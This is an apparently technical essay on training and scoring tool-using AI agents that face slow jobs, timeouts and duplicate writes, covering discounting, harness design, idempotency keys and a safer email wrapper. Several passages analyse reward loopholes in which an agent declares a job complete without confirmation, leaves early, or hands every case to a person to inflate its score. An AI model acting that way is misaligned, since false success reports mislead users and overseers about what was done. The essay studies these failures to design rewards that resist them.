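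RetryBench would still count that retry as unjustified, because some risk remains. Zhu and colleagues take the same strict approach in their recovery study, where probabilities help rank the permitted actions but can't make a prohibited one acceptable. That seems right for payments, but for a download link it would penalize a sensible retry. A developer could train on the expected value, with *C* set for each task, and report the number of unjustified retries separately.

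The best choice depends as much on the mix of hidden worlds as on the stakes. When *V* equals *C*, it changes at *p* = 1/2, so the agent learns to retry if 60 percent of timeouts in training are harmless failures, and not to retry if only 40 percent are. RetryBench weights its worlds equally for scoring, but this isn't an estimate of how often each occurs in real services. Varying the mix and giving the agent evidence about it should make the agent less likely to memorize one answer.

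### Discounting and waiting

Some training methods multiply a reward by a discount factor *γ* for each turn between an action and that reward. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) describes one such method. With *γ* = 0.99, polling 30 times reduces the credit for starting a job to 0.99³⁰, or 0.74, of the reward. A single wait takes one turn, so the credit is 0.99 of the reward whether the wait lasts ten seconds or ten hours.

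*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect a "length tax". It proves that inserting a turn that changes nothing reduces the credit of earlier turns by (1 − *γ*) times the discounted value of the rewards still to come. A poll that returns `working` is one such turn.

On AppWorld, Ma and colleagues compared a discount factor of *γ* = 0.95 with no discount. Removing the discount raised task completion by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. With the discount, the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models learned to take fewer turns and lost accuracy mainly on medium and hard tasks that needed more steps. AppWorld's tasks don't involve slow jobs, but an agent trained with a discount would probably skip useful status checks too.

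Discounting can also encourage the behaviour the developer wants. In *GEM* (2025), a model had to guess a number between 1 and 50 from hints of "larger" or "smaller". Lower values of the discount factor *γ* pushed it towards binary search, which needs the fewest turns. Unnecessary turns in that game are wasted, but when an agent is waiting on an asynchronous job, a poll may be the only way to learn that the job has failed.

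An alternative is to discount by elapsed time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard equation for actions of different lengths, in which an action that lasts *k* time steps discounts later reward by *γᵏ*. Suppose the reward loses half its value every simulated hour, and the export takes ten minutes:

| How the agent waits | Reward left, 0.99 per turn | Reward left, halving every hour |
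|---|---|---|
| 30 polls, 20 seconds apart | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| One wait of ten minutes | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| One wait of an hour | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Discounting rewards by elapsed time removes the penalty for polling and penalizes agents for sleeping longer than necessary. But it doesn't account for the tokens that polls use, so the developer needs a separate penalty for those.

She, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Wait*, combine the two costs in one score, where lower is better:

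Score = *N* × exp((*T*confirm − *T*true) / *T*true)

*N* is the number of checks, *T*true is when the job finishes and *T*confirm is when the agent finds out. Lower scores are better. For the ten-minute export, polling every 5 seconds scores 120. Checking twice, the second time exactly when the job finishes, scores 2. Checking once, five minutes late, scores 1.65, so the formula penalizes that delay less than a second check. An agent that never checks gets a perfect zero, so a reward based on the formula would have to require confirmation. She and colleagues don't offer it as a training method for live systems, since it requires the true finishing time, but that time is available in a simulator.

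Rewarding individual turns can also penalize the wrong calls. Ma and colleagues rerun the task's checks after every turn and reward any improvement. When an effect is delayed, the score changes on the turn when the effect occurs, rather than the turn that caused it. Earlier turns share in later rewards, so the call that started the export still gets credit. But the penalty for a late duplicate would also fall on every harmless status check between the retry and the moment the duplicate took effect. If the ledger records which call caused each effect, the environment can assign the reward or penalty to that call.

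### Agents that always wait, always ask or leave early

An agent that always waits looks careful in an environment that doesn't penalize elapsed time. When She et al. tested Qwen3-next on three simulated server operations with average durations of 35, 45 and 55 seconds, it slept for 60 seconds every time. Its scores were competitive even though it hadn't adapted to anything. A time penalty would barely have exposed this because the durations were so similar, but including both immediate and hour-long jobs would have.

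An agent that always hands the problem to a person never creates a duplicate. In RetryBench, leaving every outcome unresolved produces a correct ledger in two of three worlds. A fair reward has to include a penalty *h* for using the person's time. Let *p* be the probability that the original action did not take effect, *V* the value of completing it, and *C* the penalty for a duplicate. If the person answers correctly and in time, the agent retries only when it should, so asking is worth *pV* − *h*. Asking is better than an unprotected retry if *h* < (1 − *p*)*C*, and better than doing nothing if *h* < *pV*.

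With *p* at 1/3 and equal stakes of 1, the agent should ask only if the penalty for asking is less than 1/3. With no penalty, it would ask about every doubtful write that has no key. Li records the simulated operator's time as well as the agent's success. Unaided agents used about 0.6 minutes of the operator's time per episode.

Settling pending work before scoring creates its own loophole. Suppose one export in ten fails, and an agent that stays to check can always restart it successfully. If the reward depends only on the settled ledger, an agent that submits the export, declares it complete and leaves will score 0.90 on average. With a discount of 0.99 per turn, an agent that stays for 11 or more extra turns scores less than that, because 0.99¹¹ is 0.895, so the agent learns to leave without checking.

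The environment should therefore score the agent's report on what the agent knew at the time. AGIBenchmark, by Zhu and colleagues, requires agents to support their claims with observations they received. An agent that repairs some code correctly but never runs the tests on the final version passes the result check but fails the evidence check. Under the same rule, an agent that reports "export complete" gets no credit for the report if the last status it saw was `working`, even if the export later succeeds. False success reports were common in LIMBO, so this check should affect many episodes.

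### When "submitted, not yet confirmed" should earn credit

Agents also need credit for an honest report of unfinished work, or they have no reason to choose it over a guess. But if that credit is too easy to get, they will submit every job and leave. I​t should require all of the following:

- The service accepted the job, and the report includes its handle.
- The agent's latest check showed the job still running, and another check at the time of the report would have shown the same.
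- The agent had used the time available, or had evidence that the job couldn't finish in that time. This doesn't apply if the user only asked it to start the job.
- The report lists the work that remains, such as an email that the agent hasn't sent.
- The settled ledger contains no duplicates.

A write that timed out has no handle, so the agent's report should identify the request and explain why its outcome is unknown. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a handoff to a person also include the known effects, the remaining possibilities, the actions still permitted and the resources already used. They count handoffs separately from completed tasks so that a cautious agent can't inflate its success rate by handing off tasks.

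To test the rule, suppose a user wants only the export, the agent must report within 30 minutes, and the export ends after 40. The table assumes half credit for a valid pending report:

| The agent's report | Score from the state at 30 minutes | Score from the settled ledger, if the export succeeds | Score from the settled ledger, if it fails | Score under the proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
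| "Submitted, not yet confirmed", at 30 minutes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Complete", at 30 minutes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Submitted, not yet confirmed", after 10 seconds | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Scoring by the state at 30 minutes or by the settled ledger doesn't distinguish the honest report from the false one. The proposed rule does, and a report's score under it doesn't depend on whether the export later succeeds, since the agent couldn't have known that. The early report gets no credit because, after ten seconds, the agent had no evidence that the export would miss the deadline.

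Group relative policy optimization measures each attempt against its group, so the exact amount of partial credit doesn't matter when the other attempts all earn 0. For example, four attempts out of 16 that earn 0.5 get the same weights as four that earn 1. The amount does matter when other attempts in the group earn full marks for a confirmed result, so it should stay well below 1.

Training methods that estimate the value of each state also need to distinguish termination, where the task has ended, from truncation, where a time limit has cut it off. *Gymnasium* (2024), a standard interface for training environments, makes this distinction. After a truncation, the algorithm should use an estimate of the reward the agent could still have earned. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) showed in a small grid world that this let an agent learn the best long-term policy from short episodes.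 If the algorithm treats the cutoff as the end of the task, it treats a state with a running export as worthless, and the agent may learn to avoid slow tools.

Group relative policy optimization does not estimate the reward an agent would have earned if its episode had not been cut off. Letting the queue finish after the cutoff shows what happened to a pending export, but not what the agent would have done next, such as emailing the link. If the agent ends the episode itself, the algorithm should treat that as a real ending, because the agent chose to stop.

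## Whether the model, the harness or the tool contract should handle delay

Building an environment with delays, and scoring it properly, takes a lot of work. A developer could instead have the harness do the waiting, or use tools that are safe to call twice. Training on delay is the better choice only if four things are true:

1. Production tools respond before the work is finished, or show old data after a write.
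2. Agents make mistakes with such tools.
3. Practice in a simulated environment would reduce those mistakes on real tools.
4. No cheaper remedy works as well.

The first two are fairly safe. The third is largely untested, and the fourth holds only for some kinds of delay.

### Delay in real tools

Documentation from Amazon, Google and Stripe shows that such tools exist. SEP-1686, the Model Context Protocol proposal by Bansal and Chang, adds cases from Amazon and its customers. Drug researchers run analyses that take several hours, and a single call that runs a whole software test suite would time out before finishing. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) links each of its 22 faults to a reported software issue or a published study. One involves a LangChain client that can wait forever for a slow tool because it has no default time limit. This evidence shows that delays happen,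 but not what share of tool calls they affect.

How well agents handle delay depends on the model and the kind of delay. In LIMBO, frontier models almost never duplicated a write when only its reply was lost, but often did when the request was still running. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) reports that current models can handle several sub-tasks at once and react to new events without special training, although they don't always beat models trained for one domain. An agent that only needs to do something useful while a tool runs may therefore need no extra training. The case for training is stronger for errors that good models still make, such as ending a wait too early, repeating a write that is still in progress, or reporting success without confirmation.

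### What training experiments have found

*Asynchronous LLM Function Calling* (Gim, Lee and Zhong, 2024) reports the closest experiment to training on delay, though it is now old. Its system, AsyncLM, lets the model keep writing while its calls run. When a call finishes, the software inserts the result into the text the model is generating, labelled with the identifier the model gave that call. If the model has nothing else to do, it writes a marker that pauses generation until the next result arrives.

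Gim and colleagues trained small Llama models to work this way. They took existing records of function calls, worked out which calls depended on which, and gave each call a random duration between 1 millisecond and 1 second. A simulation then determined when each result would arrive. They measured how often the models made exactly the right calls in the right order, using the same call format in both columns:

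| Model | Model waits for each result | Results arrive while it works |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 57.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 53.4% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompted | 17.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 66.1% | 66.0% |

Late results lowered the small Llama model's score by about 12 percentage points before training and by almost nothing afterwards, which is good evidence that a model can learn to work with them. But training also raised the score without delay by 49 points, and there was no comparison model trained only on immediate results. The test tasks also came from the same benchmark as the training tasks. GPT-4o needed only instructions and a few examples to work with late results.

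AsyncLM's delays were also easy to handle. Every function finished within half a second, and the software delivered its result automatically, so the model never had to deal with a stale read or an ambiguous timeout. AsyncLM also relied on software rather than training to stop the model from inventing results, by blocking it from writing the marker that introduces one.

*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on more than 50,000 transcripts in which a tool fails and the agent recovers. At run time, the system also looks up the most similar of about 55 known failures and applies the recommended response. Gemma 3 12B recovered from 24 percent of failures before training, 61 percent after training, and 90 percent with the lookup added. Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 22, 49 and 80 percent, so for this model the lookup helped slightly more than the training did.

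The recommended response to a timeout is to retry with increasing waits. For an HTTP 500 error, it is to retry up to three or four times and then report the failure. Neither includes checking whether the first request went through. That is reasonable for looking up the weather, but an agent sending an email could send it several times. GPT-5 simulated the tools and graded recoveries against these responses, so a second payment could count as a successful recovery.

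AgentRobustBench has the same problem. Zhou and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on typing errors, misleading tool descriptions and decoy tools, but not on runtime errors. The training still closed about 27 percent of the accuracy gap on tasks where the first call returned a timeout or another error. They suggest the model learned "a more persistent retry policy". In their test, the harness intercepts the first call and returns an error instead of the result, and a correct retry earns full credit. If the tool had already carried out the first call, retrying would produce duplicates.

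*Bench2Robust* (2026) is less favourable to training. When tools failed, ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each changed the model's pass rate by at most one percentage point. Giving the agent guidance on how to recover raised the rate by 18 to 25 points for timeouts, server errors, rate limits and malformed responses. When a tool returned false information, however, reinforcement learning was associated with a gain of 10.5 points, while the guidance lowered the rate by 4.6 points. Stale reads also give wrong information without an error message, so this result is weak evidence that training could help with them.

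Random failures can also make training harder. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model handled occasional "tool not available" errors, but it learned more slowly and less steadily when the error rate was 10 percent. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) simulates errors during training because the model's mistakes change as it improves, and examples prepared in advance no longer match them.

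She and her colleagues argue that agents should adapt to delays instead of having engineers change the environment. Their agents learned how long to wait from a few earlier attempts shown in the prompt, so the results don't establish whether training would make this behavior last.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of practising with delay. Isolating it would require training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with immediate results and one with delayed ones, and testing both on unfamiliar slow tools. The third premise is therefore plausible but unproven. An environment that rewards every retry could also make agents worse.

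### Letting the harness wait

Bansal and Chang argue that ordinary software should do the polling. If a server splits a slow tool into one that starts the job and one that checks it, the model polls only if prompting gets it to. The harness can't poll instead, because each server splits its tools differently. A server could hide the polling inside a single long call, but someone would have to build and run a server that mostly polls another system. With standard job handles, the harness can poll any server with the same code. For jobs that last hours, Bansal and Chang would prefer the server to send a notification.

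*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) prints a harness's instructions that already divide the work this way. Under these instructions, the model should not schedule frequent checks on background work it started, because the harness will call it again when that work ends. It should poll only outside systems that the harness can't track. If an automated build takes about eight minutes, the instructions recommend two waits of 270 seconds instead of eight of 60, because every wake-up uses the cached prompt again.

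The savings can be large, as the `wait_for` tool in SentinelBench showed. In the simulation reported in *The Agent Board*, even stateless polling, which avoids a growing transcript, used 11,881 tokens on a 24-hour job, about 13 times as many as resuming the agent when the job ended.

Some models now support this arrangement directly. In OpenAI's *Async tool calling*, a developer marks a tool with `async: true`, and the model can keep working after calling it. The developer's application still runs the job, then returns the result with the original call's identifier. The application can also provide a wait tool for steps that depend on an unfinished result. The application should deliver the results before the wait tool's own reply, so the model has them when it resumes.

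The feature requires GPT-6 Astra or a later model, and it still relies on the model's judgement to work out which steps depend on the missing result. OpenAI's sample instructions include a reminder never to invent that result. The feature doesn't prevent duplicates. With the suggested wait tool, the model makes up a new handle for every call, even a repeated one, so the handle can't serve as an idempotency key.

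*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, from the Advanced Photon Source (an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory), describes a design for older model interfaces, which require a reply to every tool call before the conversation can continue. If a tool takes longer than a set time, the harness leaves it running, sends an interim reply with a job ID, and later adds the result as a new message.

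The Argonne researchers generally prefer having the harness track the job to using separate tools for submitting and checking it, because the tool's code doesn't have to change. But the harness loses track of the job if it crashes, so they recommend a durable record for any operation with lasting effects. After an interruption, the harness should check with the service before resubmitting.

In *FAME* (Kollorath, Jha and colleagues, 2026), the agent's program starts a slow tool, saves the agent's state and exits instead of waiting. When the tool finishes, it calls an address that reloads the state and continues from the next step. The workflow's designer has to mark the slow tools in advance.

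Kollorath and colleagues tested this on two tasks in which an agent repeatedly writes and runs machine-learning code. A version that kept its program running hit Amazon's 15-minute limit in three of ten coding rounds on the first task and two of three on the second. FAME completed every round. Its agent infrastructure cost about a quarter as much as Amazon's service for long-running functions. On the first task, always-on systems cost 35 to 81 times as much as FAME. These comparisons exclude the cost of the language model, which was common to all the systems.

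The fourth premise looks wrong when applied to waiting, because a model doesn't need to learn a good polling schedule if software can wake it at the right time. Harness software can also help with stale context, as Concord did by correcting old text in the prompt, but it can't make a stale read current or reveal what happened to a request that timed out.

### LIMBO's comparison of models, harnesses and contracts

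For duplicate writes, Li compared all three places for a remedy. LIMBO ran with a simple harness and with three production ones, GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes Agent and OpenAI's Codex CLI. Li then fitted a statistical model that predicts which episodes end in a duplicate and measured how much each factor contributes to the prediction. With the simple harness, the shares were:

| Factor | An immediate check can settle the matter | An immediate check can't |
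|---|---|---|
| Model | 53% | 8% |
| Tool contract | 30% | 81% |
| Type of fault | 18% | 10% |

The middle column covers lost replies, misleading server errors and half-finished batches. The last column covers late commits and redelivery.

These shares depend on which models and tools the test includes. In the experiment with production harnesses, which used only frontier models, the model's share in the middle column was 39 percent and the contract's was 42 percent. Li split the faults into the two groups after registering the analysis plan. The planned analysis combined all the faults and gave the model a share of only 9 percent.

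The choice of harness explained 3 percent of the variation in the first group of faults and none in the second. Across the four harnesses, agents produced duplicates in 26 to 30 percent of episodes. But Li gave every harness the same tools and introductory instructions, which removed some of their usual differences. A harness that treats writes differently can have a large effect, as another experiment shows. The figures are rates of exactly-once success:

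| Model | Nothing added | Written advice | Automatic retries | Protective layer | Sees pending requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 79% | 78% | 51% | 76% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 77% | 51% | 77% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 77% | 51% | 76% | 88% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 59% | 67% | 48% | 76% | 83% |

With automatic retries, the client software resends a failed request up to three times before returning anything to the model. This cut average exactly-once success from 72 to 50 percent, because every lost reply led to a duplicate. The problem would not be visible in ordinary measures, since all four models still had a task success rate of 100 percent, and episodes took 0.7 simulated minutes instead of 1.7 and used about 30 percent fewer tokens.

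The protective layer attaches idempotency keys where the tool accepts them, checks before repeating a write, and blocks repeats that it can't check. It also tells the model when an outcome is unknown. The layer brought the weakest model up to the level of the others, but made GPT-6 Sol slightly worse.

GPT-6 Sol had trouble with late commits. According to its notice, the layer would check before any identical retry. With that notice, the model asked the human operator in only 3 percent of episodes, down from 12, and checked and retried in 88 percent, up from 59. Because the layer couldn't detect requests still in progress, duplicates rose from 50 to 71 percent. Li suggests attaching keys silently, or reporting the uncertainty without promising to resolve it.

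The last column is for an ideal layer that can see requests still in progress, which no real client can do. Even this layer couldn't stop redelivery from duplicating writes that lacked keys. Changing the contract so that every write accepted a key did much more. These are the duplicate rates for the same four models:

| Fault | Original contracts | Keys on every write | Keys, with the layer attaching them |
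|---|---|---|---|
| Reply lost | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Misleading server error | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Late commit | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| Half-finished batch | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 7% | 0% |

Agents attached a key in 98 percent of the faulted episodes without help from the layer. In a separate test with GPT-5.6 Sol, putting a key on every write cut the duplicate rate from 35–37 percent to zero in all four harnesses.

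Better documentation is a much easier change, and it can reduce duplicates. In LIMBO, they rose from 22 to 34 percent without the notes on lag. Adding a warning that a write was not idempotent didn't help, with duplicates at 24 percent. Agents seem to benefit from facts they can act on, such as how long a search may lag. Liu and colleagues found with RetryBench that the description of the key matters too.

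### Where better tools and harnesses fall short

An agent's developer usually can't add idempotency keys to someone else's service. In LIMBO, only two of the 11 kinds of write that are unsafe to repeat accept keys, and Li thinks many real services offer fewer. MCP lets a server declare a tool safe to repeat, but only as a hint. Li would like a standard key for every write that is unsafe to repeat, a way to check each write's status, and documented limits on lag and processing time.

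Without a key, the model or the harness has to decide whether to repeat a write whose outcome is unknown. In the late-commit episodes where agents never repeated the write, 99 percent ended with exactly one copy. The difficulty is recognising when not to repeat the write, and models differ greatly in this, as LIMBO's late-commit results showed. Although the contract explains more of the variation, the model's decisions can still matter when the contract offers no protection.

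Prompting is an easier alternative, but the strongest models, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, did no better with Li's written advice. That advice included an instruction to consult a person or report uncertainty if the agent couldn't confirm that an irreversible action had failed. Training on matched cases, where the same timeout sometimes hides a late commit, might teach this behavior more reliably, but no published result yet shows that it does.

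Agents also run raw shell commands, which often have no job handle, idempotency key or documented delay. In the test described in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, the command that had supposedly timed out after three seconds held up the turn for 45 seconds. A well-designed harness can track such processes, but it can't determine whether a script the agent has just written is safe to run again.

### Retries hidden in tools that agents write

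An agent that writes code can turn several calls into one tool of its own. The following hypothetical wrapper looks like sensible error handling, but it hides a blind retry:

```python
def email_link(to, link):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return mail.send(to, link)
        except Timeout:
            time.sleep(2 ** attempt)
    raise SendFailed()
```

If the first message goes out but its reply gets lost, the wrapper sends a second message and returns success, and the transcript shows one successful call. If all three replies get lost, the accountant gets three emails and the agent sees a failure, so it may run the wrapper again.

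Retries in different layers also multiply. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a harness that tries to reach its model provider three times in each of up to six rounds, for a maximum of 18 attempts. Those requests only fetch a model's reply. But if the mail library above also tried each request three times, one call to `email_link` could send nine emails.

A safer wrapper tries once and keeps a record:

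```python
def email_link(intent, to, link):
    if log.claim(intent, status="unknown"):   # saved before sending
        try:
            message = mail.send(to, link)
            log.update(intent, status="sent", message=message.id)
        except Rejected:                      # definitely not sent
            log.release(intent)
            raise
        except (Timeout, ServerError):
            pass                              # may have gone out, or still may
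    return log.get(intent)
```

`intent` is a label for one intended email, such as "November invoices to the accountant". The `claim` function succeeds only the first time it receives a given label, so calling the wrapper again after a timeout returns "unknown" instead of sending another message. The log must survive a crash, and the harness should supply the label, because if the model generated a new one for each attempt, every claim would succeed and the email could be sent twice.

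This wrapper never sends the same intended email twice, but the accountant may not receive it at all. The agent still has to search the sent mail later and, if the email isn't there, report that it doesn't know whether the email was sent. If the mail service accepted idempotency keys, the wrapper could use `intent` as the key and retry safely for as long as the service stored the key.

A protective layer that checks only for repeated tool calls would miss the first wrapper, because the harness registers a single program run. The layer has to sit between the program and the mail service. The Argonne researchers similarly recommend that scripts packaged with an agent's skills use the same controlled interface to laboratory instruments as the harness. In training, the effect ledger can catch the duplicates if it records every outgoing message, not just the agent's calls.
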